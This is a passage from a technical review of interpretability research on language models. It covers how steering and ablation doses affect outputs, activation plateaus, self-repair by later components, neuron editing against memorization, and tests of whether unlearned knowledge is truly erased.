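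Steering had no clear effect in some models, including phi-4-mini-instruct. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that these models may represent the persona nonlinearly or not at all, or that the method of building the vector failed. In the models that did respond, steering typically worked at only one or a few layers.

### Later layers that absorb a small push

Another kind of sudden change appears when researchers alter the state of a single token near the start of the network. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) ran GPT-2 Small on ten-token texts. Just before the second of the 12 layers, they turned the residual stream vector at the last position towards a random direction, keeping its length fixed. They measured the effect with the KL divergence, which describes how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when the two are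 identical. The divergence barely changed until the vector had turned by about 40 degrees. This flat region, or activation plateau, was missing when they started from a randomly generated state instead of a real one.

Part of the flatness comes from the measure. For a last-layer unit whose logit rates are constant, the KL divergence at a small dose is

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \frac{\delta^2}{2}\sum_j p_j\,(s_j-\bar{s})^2$$

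so it starts out flat even though every logit changes in a straight line. In the earlier three-token example, it is 0.0015 at a dose of 0.1 and 0.17 at a dose of 1. The contrast between real and random starting states still needs an explanation, but a flat start on a KL graph isn't enough to show that the network absorbs anything.

In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by measuring the straight-line distance between the altered and original states after the final layer. If that state responded linearly, the distance would grow in proportion to the push from the start. They pushed the residual stream in 100 steps of 0.5, at the same early point in GPT-2 Small, and the distance rose slowly at first, then much more sharply. When they pushed towards a state taken from another text, the distance grew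 fastest after an average of 41.1 steps, or a push of about 21. That state was about 40 away on average, so the sharpest change came roughly halfway there.

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) studied this in two families of open models, OLMo and Qwen2, with between 0.5 and 7 billion weights. They took pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". The most probable next words are "quiet" for the first and "a" for the second. They ran the model on one prompt but replaced the last token's state after the first layer with a mixture of that state and the corresponding state from the other prompt. They tried 50 evenly spaced mixtures, from entirely one state to entirely the other.

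For dissimilar pairs like this one, the final state of Qwen2-0.5B hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. The logit difference between the two likely next words followed nearly the same curve, so the jump also affected the prediction. For similar pairs, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curve was close to a straight line. Janiak and colleagues conclude that dissimilar prompts occupy separate stable regions, where small changes have little effect on the output.

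They then repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books. The jump was sharper in larger models. The curves were nearly straight in untrained models and became steeper during training. The steepest slope of each separate curve also increased, so the median over many pairs did not sharpen only because the individual jumps moved closer together. The researchers saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

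Hundreds or thousands of last-layer gates changed sign between the two ends of a mixture in Qwen2-0.5B, although the output typically crossed only one boundary. The jump is therefore not a single neuron switching on.

In *Activation plateaus: where and how they emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) traced the effect through the 36 layers of GPT-2 Large. Each layer flattened the plateaus a little more and made the boundary sharper. The plateaus disappeared when the researchers held every MLP's output at its average over all the mixtures, but doing the same to the attention outputs made little difference. The plateaus were almost unchanged in the version that Baroni and colleagues had retrained without LayerNorm. So these models can produce a flat region at small doses without normalisation, although normalisation can flatten a curve at large doses.

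Later work presents the same behaviour as a form of correction. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) reports signs that later layers bring the residual stream back towards its normal path after it is moved to an unusual position, depending on the layer and the position. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) rotated states through full circles in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models and measured how far the output moved per degree. They found that each real state sat in a basin, a region where a block of layers draws nearby states closer together relative to the surrounding space. Two real states usually had a barrier between them, where the layers pushed states apart. Artificial states with the same average and correlations as real ones mostly shared one basin. Many of these tests removed all preceding text except the start marker,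 so the basins may look different with a full prompt.

### Do some directions end the plateau sooner?

If later layers correct random disturbances but respond to meaningful ones, a push along a concept should leave the plateau at a smaller dose than a random push. Heimersheim and Mendel reported something like this for pushes towards another real state. In Giglemiani and colleagues' experiments, the sharp change came after 41.1 steps towards another real state, compared with 52.5 steps towards random states with matching statistics.

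Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in that comparison. Moving from a state towards any other state also subtracts part of the original, which has a large effect of its own. They instead added the difference between two other states at layer 6 of GPT-2 Small and averaged the KL divergence over about two million tokens. Real and random states then gave nearly the same curves. Heimersheim and Mendel added a note to their report saying they were less confident in the result. The new curves still showed a plateau, typically beginning flat and then rising almost linearly.

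In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested directions for concepts such as gender, wealth and verb tense. They rotated the activations after layer 2 in six models, including Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and measured the median change at the second-to-last layer over 30 short texts. They compared single directions with mixtures of two. An exponent of 2 in their formula means that only the total size of the intervention matters, and a higher exponent means that single directions have more effect than mixtures. The exponent was about 2.3 for concept directions and about 2 for random directions.

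The difference is consistent across the models but small. For two equally sensitive concepts, an exponent of 2.3 means that an even mixture has to go about 5% further than either concept alone. The researchers also define the end of a plateau as the angle at which the response reaches half of a reference maximum. A response that rises in a straight line also reaches half of its maximum, so that angle alone isn't evidence of a plateau.

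### How can steering be linear if there are plateaus?

In the persona experiments, the log-odds began to change at the smallest strengths, whereas a small push in the plateau experiments did very little. The two sets of experiments used different measures, directions and layers, so these findings may not conflict.

How sudden a change looks depends partly on how it is measured. Suppose that steering raises the log-odds of "Yes" against "No" from −2 to −1.8. The probability of "Yes" goes from 12% to 14%, and the KL divergence is about 0.002, far below the 0.5 that Heimersheim and Mendel used to mark a clear change. This is a visible step along a straight line on a graph of log-odds, but a graph of KL divergence looks flat.

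Plateaus in the distance between final states need another explanation. A mixture of the states for "very" and "in" doesn't correspond to any word, and later layers appear to treat it as one word or the other. A persona vector, by contrast, is an average difference over many texts. Ordinary text can express a trait more or less strongly, so later layers may have learned during training to respond to a trait by degrees. This is a guess, but the nearly straight curves for similar prompts fit it.

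The clearest plateaus also come from interventions in the first few layers, which leave almost the whole network to act on the change. When Janiak and colleagues moved the mixture from layer 1 to layer 7 of the 28-layer Qwen2-1.5B, the curve became smoother but kept a clear jump. The persona vector was applied at layer 12 of 32, which probably reduces any plateau but leaves 20 layers that could produce one.

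How Bigelow and colleagues chose the layer may matter as much as its depth. They tried every second layer at strengths of −1, 0 and 1 and kept the one where steering worked best. A layer with a plateau wider than 1 would have shown no effect in that search. So some layers where steering seemed to fail might have responded at higher strengths, and the layer they kept probably had little or no plateau.

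They also fitted their equation to averages over 100 sampled sequences, which can hide sudden changes in individual prompts. Finlayson and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote the persona study, suggest that steering moves a state from one basin to another, which would make such changes plausible. When steering from English to Chinese, they chose the strength separately for each case so that the state landed in the Chinese basin. Under greedy decoding, this produced 19% fewer non-Chinese tokens and 4% more Chinese tokens than a fixed strength. The improvement is consistent with basins, but also with the simpler conclusion of Taimeskhanov and colleagues that the best strength depends on the prompt.

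A direct test would be to steer one prompt with one vector at one layer, and record the log-odds and the distance between final states at closely spaced strengths. If the distance stayed flat while the log-odds changed linearly with strength, the two descriptions would be compatible even for one intervention.

### One changed token changes the rest of the text

In the three-token example, greedy decoding switches from "dog" to "cat" at a dose of 1, although the probability of "dog" falls only from 38.6% to 38.1% between doses of 0.99 and 1.01. The model then predicts the next token from text that contains "cat" instead of "dog", so every later token can differ too.

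The probability of a complete continuation is a product of next-token probabilities:

$$P(t_1,\ldots,t_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(t_i \mid \text{prompt}, t_1,\ldots,t_{i-1})$$

If each factor changes smoothly with the dose, so does the product. If we sampled 1,000 texts at each of the two doses, we would expect about 386 to begin with "dog" at the lower dose and 381 at the higher dose, a difference too small to distinguish from chance variation. The switch occurs only when the selection rule always gives the same output for the same probabilities. Sampling with a fixed random seed also meets this condition, so comparing two texts sampled with the same seed can show a jump.

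A longer text has more positions where the leading token can switch. If a tiny increase in dose has a 0.5% chance of changing the leading token at each of 200 positions, independently of the others, the chance that at least one changes is 63%. The first change could be a comma or the word that determines what the rest of the answer is about.

Greedy decoding does have an advantage in steering experiments. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used it so that any difference between two outputs would come from the steering strength alone. The researchers also ran the model at zero strength to measure any difference between their copy of the model and the software that had produced the original responses. This control is useful because a small numerical difference might change a token when the top two candidates are nearly tied.

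An average score can be misleading when texts generated at the same steering strength fall into two distinct groups. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* used a judge to score steered responses from 0 to 100 and looked for the strength at which the average was 30. That strength was hard to determine because most responses were either largely on topic or completely derailed. An average of 30 could come from 30% of responses scoring 100 and 70% scoring 0. The proportion of derailed responses could then rise gradually with strength, even though hardly any responses were partly derailed. A token chosen early in the text could send otherwise similar responses into different groups, but differences between prompts could produce the same pattern.

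### A model fed its own averaged output

Small differences can also build up even when no token is chosen. In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) gave a model a fixed prompt followed by one input vector. The average of all the token vectors, weighted by the model's next-token probabilities, became the next input. Jones repeated this step many times while varying the steering strength and the temperature.

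In some settings the loop settled into a repeating sequence of most probable tokens. In others it was chaotic, meaning it didn't settle and nearby states moved apart exponentially. Jones found both behaviours in three model families, with sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion weights.

A detailed map of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct covers steering strengths from 6.25% to 7.75% of the length of a typical residual vector, in steps of about 0.003% of that length. About 30% of the combinations of strength and temperature were chaotic, and they lay next to combinations that gave repeating text.

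Jones points out that this loop differs from ordinary text generation. Ordinary generation adds one chosen token at a time, whereas the loop replaces a single input with an average of many tokens and never lengthens the text. The map therefore doesn't show how often a chatbot would change its answer after an equally small change in steering.

The loop shows how smooth steps can lead to a real threshold. Each pass through a dense model, one that uses all of its weights for every token, is a smooth function of the input and the steering strength. At certain strengths, however, a repeating sequence disappears, and the loop's long-term behaviour changes in kind. After any fixed number of passes, the state still depends smoothly on the strength, but the curve relating them can become too steep to measure. In the chaotic part of a wider map, the natural logarithm of a typical small difference grew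 by 0.30 per pass. At that rate, the difference would grow about 20-fold in ten passes and about ten-trillion-fold in a hundred, if it stayed small throughout.

Jones also found that in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the extra growth caused by steering came mainly from the last part of each pass, where several tokens compete for probability, and not from the transformer layers before it. The evidence was weaker in the 7-billion-weight Qwen model, where the estimate did not rule out that this last part contributed nothing.

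### Testing for a step with a finer grid of doses

Measuring the response at more closely spaced doses around an apparent jump can show whether it is a true step. A smooth curve looks straight over a short enough interval, so each tenfold reduction in spacing should eventually make the largest change between neighbouring doses ten times smaller. At a true step, that change stays the same size. The table compares a steep sigmoid, whose log-odds rise by 20 per unit of dose, with a true step from 0% to 100%. In both cases, the jump lies midway between two measured doses.

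| Spacing of doses | Sigmoid: largest change | Sigmoid: change ÷ spacing | Step: largest change | Step: change ÷ spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99% | 1.0 | 100% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 46% | 4.6 | 100% | 10 |
| 0.01 | 5.0% | 5.0 | 100% | 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.50% | 5.0 | 100% | 1,000 |

At a dose spacing of 1, the sigmoid and the step are practically identical. As the spacing shrinks, the change between adjacent doses divided by the spacing approaches a fixed slope for the sigmoid but grows without limit for the step. The measurement has to use probabilities or logits from a single prompt, not the greedily decoded token.

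The test can't distinguish a steep sigmoid from a plateau that gives way smoothly, because both look straight when the doses are spaced closely enough. Telling them apart requires plotting the whole curve on the log-odds scale. If the sudden change comes only from the sigmoid's steepness in probability, as in the equation for personas, the log-odds form a straight line throughout. If later layers absorb small pushes, the curve is nearly flat at first and then bends upward.

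The plateau boundaries found so far seem to be steep but smooth. Shinkle and Heimersheim calculated how strongly the MLP outputs respond to tiny changes in their inputs, and this sensitivity peaked clearly at the boundary. Because the peak is finite, a fine enough grid would show a slope rather than a jump. Janiak and colleagues used 50 mixtures spaced 0.02 apart, which is close enough to locate a boundary but may leave only a few points on the slope.

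The architecture gives a reason to expect smooth curves in many models. Jones notes that the attention, normalisation, activation function and softmax in the dense models he studied are all smooth functions. With a fixed prompt, their next-token probabilities should therefore have no true steps at any dose. A mixture-of-experts model, however, sends each token through only a few of its many MLPs, called experts, and a routing rule selects those with the highest scores. A tiny change in the residual stream can replace one expert with another and make the logits themselves jump, just as a tiny change in the logits can switch the token that greedy decoding picks.

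Rounding limits how fine the grid can be. Jones used 64-bit numbers to compare exact derivatives of the feedback loop with estimates from pairs of nearby inputs. The estimates improved as the inputs moved closer together, until the spacing reached about three millionths. Below that, rounding errors made them worse again. With 16-bit numbers, this happens at a much wider spacing. If a jump remains at every spacing, repeating the run in a more precise format can help show whether rounding caused it. In a mixture-of-experts model, the jump may also come from a change in the selected experts at that dose, which is worth checking too.

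## Is a suppressed token erased?

If Davies released the clamp on the dog neuron and ran the same prompt again, the model would give "dog" the same probability as before the clamp, because the weights are unchanged. A clamp could therefore erase something for at most one forward pass, meaning one run of the model over a text. Its effects can last longer only through the words already written and the internal values that generation software usually stores for earlier tokens.

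Even within the run, clamping one MLP neuron removes very little information. The clamp changes how much the neuron adds to the residual stream, but whatever the neuron read stays in the stream. Because the clamped neuron adds a fixed amount, a later layer could in principle subtract it and recover everything that made the neuron respond. Later attention heads can also read the earlier words of the prompt. Experiments would have to test whether trained models use the information that remains.

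### How later components make up for a missing one

Later components often offset part of the loss when researchers ablate an earlier one, an effect known as self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for single attention heads in Pythia and GPT-2 models and in Llama-7B. They replaced a head's output with its output on an unrelated text, which removes the head's original contribution from the residual stream. Later heads and neurons then read a changed stream and write different outputs to it, and the final normalisation divides the result by a different number.

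A head's direct effect (DE) is the amount that its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token. If nothing else responded, ablation would lower the logit by that amount, so the repair is the difference:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and the logit falls by only 0.2 without it, the other components have made up 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but on average it was incomplete. On some tokens there was almost no repair, while on others it exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing the head raised the correct token's logit.

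Part of the repair came from normalisation. Removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and all the logits move further apart. If the divisor falls by 2%, a 10-logit gap between two tokens grows by 0.2. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this restored about 30% of a head's direct effect, on the 2% of tokens where that effect was largest. They had to limit each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 to get a usable average, and they call the figure directional rather than precise. The 30% is a share of the direct effect, although the paper's discussion treats it as a share of the repair. In the example above, 30% of the 0.5 direct effect is 0.15, which would be half of the repair.

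Another part came from what the paper calls anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds $x$ to a token's logit and a later neuron, responding to the head, subtracts $0.7x$. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. The final MLP in Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, and in over 40% of cases the one that repaired the most restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda give no overall share for such neurons, because small changes to the set-up could alter it. The neurons responsible also differed between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked in the top ten for repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

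Neither mechanism shows that the information survived somewhere else. A smaller divisor enlarges every difference between logits, including those the head didn't affect, and a neuron that stops subtracting hasn't supplied the token from another source. Better evidence would be a component that starts adding to the token's logit once the head is removed.

### Released suppression and active backup

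In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured these kinds of repair separately. They used prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Retrieval heads copy the right name from the text and raise its logit, while copy-suppression heads lower it. The researchers set retrieval heads to zero and tracked the log-odds of the right name against the wrong one.

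With ten retrieval heads removed from GPT-2 XL, the rest of the network restored 0.97 logits. Weaker suppression accounted for 0.32 of this and the remaining heads and MLPs for 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation.

They then compared Pythia models of different sizes after removing a similar contribution from each. To find out how much the responding heads mattered, they repeated the test with those heads frozen at their normal output. All the values in the table are average changes in log-odds over 2,000 prompts:

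| Model | Contribution removed | Loss at the output | Loss with backup heads frozen | Loss with backup and suppression heads frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the small model, the right name's lead grew slightly after the ablation. In the large model, the lead fell by 0.58 logits, about two-thirds of what the researchers removed, and backup heads prevented a further loss of 0.30. The large model's lead averaged about 4.3 logits before the ablation, so the odds in favour of the right name fell from roughly 75 to 1 down to 42 to 1, a change that would seldom affect greedy decoding.

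The decline with size was not perfectly regular, and the experiment covers a single task. Nobody would expect erasure in that task, because "Mary" is still in the prompt for any remaining head to copy.

### Does the compensation switch on?

The term "backup" suggests a component that is idle until another one fails. An ordinary ablation can't test this because it compares only two states. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) used a series of doses instead in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion weights whether statements were true or false, pairing each true statement with a false one that differed in a single detail. One or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the models' preference for the right verdict.

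They placed every possible clamp of a core neuron on one scale:

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

Here $v$ is the imposed value, $m$ is the midpoint between the neuron's values on the two paired statements, and $\Delta$ is its value on the partner statement minus its value on the present one. An untouched neuron has $\lambda=1$, a neuron with no information about the verdict has $\lambda=0$, and one set to its value on the partner statement has $\lambda=-1$. Suppose a neuron's value is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one (invented figures). Setting it to zero on the true statement gives $\lambda=-2$, which removes the signal for "true" and also pushes the neuron further towards "false" than the false statement does.

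The researchers then measured how much each of 81 later units contributed to the verdict as the core moved along this scale. For 68 of them, the contribution followed a line with a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights, which worked against the core and did so less in proportion to the weakening of its signal. The researchers fitted the lines at $\lambda=1$, 0 and −1 and used them to predict the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5, which accounted for 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. The response levelled off beyond −1.

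For these units, compensation is graded and was present before the intervention. The units were chosen because their output weights favour or oppose words such as "true" and "false", so the proportion of counterweights may be different in the network as a whole. Ahmad and colleagues also found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change in the units they checked. The earlier 30% is a share of a different quantity, so the two figures don't conflict. The intervention was also different, and moving a neuron to its partner's value doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream.

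### Editing what a neuron writes

A change to the weights persists in later runs, so the argument that the token returns when the clamp is removed doesn't apply. In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) tried to stop models from reciting passages of their training text. Their method edits a neuron's output weight vector $\mathbf{v}$ and leaves the activation $a$ that multiplies it unchanged, whereas ablation sets $a$ to zero. Given the prompt "It is a truth universally acknowledged, that a", the model kept reciting the passage when one neuron's activation was set to zero, but produced different text when that neuron's vector was edited.

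The method tries to change the neuron's effect on one token $t$ and leave its effect on all others as it was. Let $p=\mathbf{u}_t\cdot\mathbf{v}$ be the neuron's original push on that token per unit of activation. If the neuron supports the token, the method requests a push of $-\beta p$, with $\beta=20$. This is a change of $-(1+\beta)p$. No vector can deliver it exactly, because the vocabulary has many more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, and moving one token's logit moves others too. The best compromise achieves only a fraction $c$ of the request, so the new push is

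$$p' = p - (1+\beta)\,c\,p = p\,\bigl[1-(1+\beta)c\bigr]$$

With $\beta=20$, the factor in brackets is $1-21c$:

| Realised fraction $c$ | Neuron's support for the token, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.79 |
| 0.03 | 0.37 |
| 1/21 ≈ 0.048 | 0 |
| 0.10 | −1.1 |
| 0.20 | −3.2 |

The edit reverses the neuron's support for the token only if $c$ exceeds 1/21. Below that, it only weakens the support. The fraction depends only on the token and the LM-head, and the fractions for the whole vocabulary add up to the number of dimensions. In Llama 3.1 8B, with 4,096 dimensions and 128,256 tokens, the average would be about 0.032. The same setting would therefore leave an average token with about a third of its support from the edited neuron.

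Hakimi and colleagues tested the method on 634 passages of 20 tokens that OLMo-7B could reproduce. They generated 21 continuations of each passage's opening by greedy decoding, beam search (which follows several likely continuations at once) and random sampling. A passage counted as recoverable if any of the 21 closely matched the original. When the edits targeted one position, all 28 passages with a median realised fraction below 0.05 stayed recoverable. Of the 256 passages with a fraction of at least 0.20, 43.36% stayed recoverable.

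The researchers call this an association, since the two groups also differ in their tokens, contexts, activations and edited neurons. The direction of the association fits the formula, but 43% is a high survival rate for edits that made each neuron suppress its token at least three times as strongly as it had promoted it. One reason may be that other parts of the network still promoted the token.

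The scoring may also be a factor. "Closely matched" meant a BLEU score, a measure of overlapping word sequences, of at least 0.75, and a 20-token passage with one token changed in the middle would still score about 0.86. When the researchers edited at whichever position looked easiest to change, the model could still recover 50% of passages by this standard, but only 5.21% word for word. Apparently the model often failed to produce the targeted word but recited the rest of the passage.

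The stronger version of the method, which edits at several positions and makes up to five changes per passage, left 14.51% of passages recoverable under greedy decoding and 24.45% under the full test. For REVS, an earlier editing method, the figures were 12.62% and 32.02%, so greedy decoding alone would have made REVS look better. With up to 20 changes, the share recoverable under the full test fell to 2.05%. However, the edits then spoiled 53% of the model's correct predictions of the same tokens in other contexts, compared with 19% at five changes, so the stronger suppression was partly a general loss of the ability to predict those tokens. Hakimi and colleagues say their results don't establish that the underlying information was removed.

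### Damping only part of a neuron's range

Another way to limit side effects is to intervene only when a neuron's activation is in the range typical of the target concept. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) recorded activations on texts from labelled categories, such as sports and business news. They use "neuron" to mean one coordinate of a layer's output vector. Many neurons responded to several categories, but each category's values formed a bell curve, often with a different centre. The researchers therefore defined a category's range as its mean plus or minus 2.5 standard deviations, and set a neuron to zero only when its value fell inside that range.

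They applied this to 30% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer of Llama-3.2-3B and 50% in GPT-2. These are the changes in accuracy on DBPedia, a set of texts in 14 categories:

| Model and intervention | Target category | Other categories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, whole neurons set to zero | −81 points | −15 points |
| GPT-2, range only | −78 points | −1.5 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B, whole neurons set to zero | −99 points | −91 points |
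| Llama-3.2-3B, range only | −99 points | −66 points |

The range method affected the target almost as strongly and everything else less. The side effects nearly disappeared in GPT-2 but remained severe in Llama because its ranges for different categories overlap.

Haider and colleagues also tried halving the activations in Llama instead of zeroing them. For one category, target accuracy fell by 97 points whether they halved the neurons everywhere or only within the range, while accuracy on the other categories fell by 41 and 28 points respectively. Their preferred version, adaptive damping, multiplies an activation $h$ by

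$$0.5\cdot\frac{|h-\mu|}{2.5\,\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the category's mean and standard deviation. A typical value for the category goes to zero, and one at the edge of the range keeps half its size. This caused the least damage to other categories.

All of these range rules add a threshold to the intervention. They zero or halve an activation just inside the range but leave one just outside it unchanged. A tiny difference in the input can therefore make the logits jump, even in a model that otherwise responds smoothly.

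The paper describes these tests as concept erasure, but the masking operates only while the model runs, and a drop in accuracy doesn't show what the model still represents. Accuracy can also stay high when the right answer loses most of its probability. In BERT, zeroing whole neurons lowered the average probability of the right DBPedia category from 99% to about 21%, but accuracy fell by less than three points because that category still nearly always ranked first.

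### Removing a direction from the state

Linear concept erasure has a stricter aim, which is to leave nothing in the internal state that a linear classifier could use to detect the concept. Directional ablation is a simple relative. It takes a difference-of-means vector like those used for steering, scales it to a unit vector $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$, and removes that component from every state:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\,(\hat{\mathbf{r}}\cdot\mathbf{x})$$

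Clamping an MLP neuron leaves the neuron's input in the stream, but this operation removes part of the stream. States that differed only along $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ become identical, so every later layer processes them identically. The average states with and without the concept also become equal, so a linear classifier trained in the usual way on the new states can do no better than a constant prediction.

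That guarantee doesn't extend to nonlinear classifiers. Suppose that along some other direction, texts with the concept sit at −1 or 1 equally often, and texts without it sit at 0. Both groups average 0, but a classifier can still separate them by their distance from zero, and a later MLP could do the same.

When Haider and colleagues applied directional ablation at layer 14 of Llama-3.2-3B, it eliminated the target and the other categories alike and made the model's general predictions very poor. Because the damage was so severe, the result can't show whether ablation removed the concept specifically. It is also weak evidence about linear erasure in general, because it comes from one layer of one model.

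### Does unlearned knowledge come back?

Unlearning retrains a model to behave as if it had never been trained on certain documents. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) sets a demanding ideal in which the mutual information between the new weights and the removed documents should approach zero, so that nothing about the documents' contents could be learned from the weights. Nobody can measure this mutual information directly for a large model, so researchers test whether the knowledge returns.

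One test of erasure is to train the unlearned model on the removed material again. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) did this with Llama 2 and TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors. Models treated with three common unlearning methods rapidly regained the answers. Models treated with the paper's own method resisted relearning better, but not as well as a model retrained without the material. The comparison with the retrained model is necessary because any model would eventually learn the facts from this training, so only unusually fast learning suggests that something had remained.

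Further training on other material avoids this difficulty. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that unlearned models tended to recover the forgotten content after training on harmless data that didn't include it. The weights must therefore still have held at least part of that content.

Some papers propose explanations for this. According to *Erase or Hide?* (2025), unlearning can train neurons to suppress the display of knowledge while leaving the knowledge in place. These neurons would be trained versions of the counterweights described above, and further training could undo them. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* found that unlearning mainly changes the dominant directions in a model's internal states and that relearning mainly restores them. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a mathematical account in which training on a related topic also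 raises the probability of the hidden answers. Its assumptions cover knowledge gained in fine-tuning, such as facts about the TOFU authors, but not knowledge from the model's original training.

### What would justify the word "erased"?

To test whether information has been erased, we can compare the altered model with one trained without that information and see whether it does any better. We can't require a probability of zero, because softmax never produces one, and even a model that had never seen a fact would occasionally guess it.

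Rewording the prompt is the easiest test of erasure, and it is enough to rule out many claims. Searching for the original word isn't enough, because a synonym can replace it, as "casket" replaced "coffin" in Ronge and colleagues' test.

Sampling tests whether the model can still produce an answer that is no longer its top prediction. *Leak@k* (2025) criticises the common practice of judging unlearning by greedy decoding alone, and shows a case where sampling one sensitive token made the next ones much more likely. If each attempt has a 2% chance of revealing the answer, 50 independent attempts have a 64% chance of revealing it at least once. Even if 21 independent samples show no leak, a 13% chance of a leak on each attempt is still compatible with that result at the usual 95% level.

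To probe a model, a researcher trains a small classifier to predict the missing information from the model's internal states, then tests it on new examples. A successful probe is evidence against erasure only if the same kind of probe fails on the comparison model, because the prompt itself may reveal the answer. If a linear probe fails, a nonlinear trace of the kind described above may remain, so the test should include both linear and nonlinear probes.

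Further training is the hardest test to pass. The altered model should be trained on unrelated data as well as the removed material, with a count of how many examples it needs before the answer returns. If it needs as many as the model that never had the information, and the other tests also find no advantage, "erased" is a reasonable description. If it needs a tenth as many, its weights kept something that made relearning easier.

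## How should the effect of a dose be measured and reported?

The choice of units on either axis of a dose-response curve can make the same effect look gradual or sudden. Averaging over prompts can also mislead, because the average curve may have a shape that no single prompt's curve has.

### Units for the dose

The simplest unit of dose is the raw coefficient, the number that multiplies the steering vector. Its meaning depends on the length of the vector and the size of the state it changes. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B has a norm (length) of about 75 at layer 22 and about 188 at layer 24. A vector of length 20 is therefore 27% of the stream's length at layer 22 but only 11% at layer 24. The paper attributes garbled output at layer 24 to a force about 2.5 times larger than at layer 22. That would make sense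 if the software multiplied each coefficient by the norm, but the paper's formula has no such step.

Dividing the dose by the norm of the residual stream makes doses much more comparable across models. In an independent researcher's preprint, *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) estimated the dose that produced half of the full effect on chat prompts for six combinations of model and steering task. The highest dose was 479 times the lowest in raw units and 21.7 times the lowest after division by the norm, so equal fractions of the norm can still have quite different effects in different models. Without Gemma-3-12B, the ratio after division was only 2.7.

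The dose for a single unit can be reported as a multiple of its largest natural activation, which shows how far a clamp goes beyond the unit's normal range. The maximum depends on how much text the researchers searched, since ten million tokens will usually contain a higher value than ten thousand. Standard deviations are less sensitive to one extreme value and suit neurons whose activations spread fairly evenly around an average, but they can mislead for sparse features. If a feature is at 0 on 99% of tokens and at 10 on the rest, its standard deviation is about 1. Clamping it at 10 is then a change of ten standard deviations, although 10 is its normal value when active.

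None of these units suits every experiment. A paper that gives the raw dose, the length of the vector, the norm of the stream and the unit's natural range lets readers convert between the units.

### Rotation and change of length

Adding a vector turns the residual stream towards the vector's direction and usually also makes the stream longer. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, argue that researchers should control these two changes separately. If the stream $\mathbf{x}$ has norm $r$ and its cosine with a steering direction $\mathbf{s}$ of length 1 is $c$, then adding $\alpha\mathbf{s}$ gives

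$$\frac{\lVert\mathbf{x}'\rVert}{r} = \sqrt{1+\frac{2c\alpha}{r}+\frac{\alpha^2}{r^2}}, \qquad c' = \frac{rc+\alpha}{\lVert\mathbf{x}'\rVert}$$

The cosine $c'$ is 0 when the new state is at right angles to the steering direction and 1 when it points exactly along it. The same push has very different effects on short and long states. In this example, $\alpha$ is 100 and each state starts at right angles to the steering direction:

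| Original norm | New norm | Change in length | Rotation | New cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 112 | × 2.24 | 63° | 0.89 |
| 100 | 141 | × 1.41 | 45° | 0.71 |
| 200 | 224 | × 1.12 | 27° | 0.45 |

Aparin and Gaintseva tested six steering methods on seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. They intervened three-quarters of the way through each model. Two of their four datasets covered sentiment, one truthfulness and one toxicity.

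The first test used unsteered states. Linear classifiers identified the concepts about as accurately from states scaled to equal length as from the original states, while classifiers given only the length did little better than guessing. The information about these concepts was therefore in the direction of the state.

The length of a token's state still affected output quality. One comparison used two methods that turned every token's state to the same cosine, but one let the length grow and the other restored the original length. At high cosines, restoring the length often raised perplexity (the exponential of cross-entropy, where higher is worse) much more than letting it grow, and lowered MMLU accuracy more.

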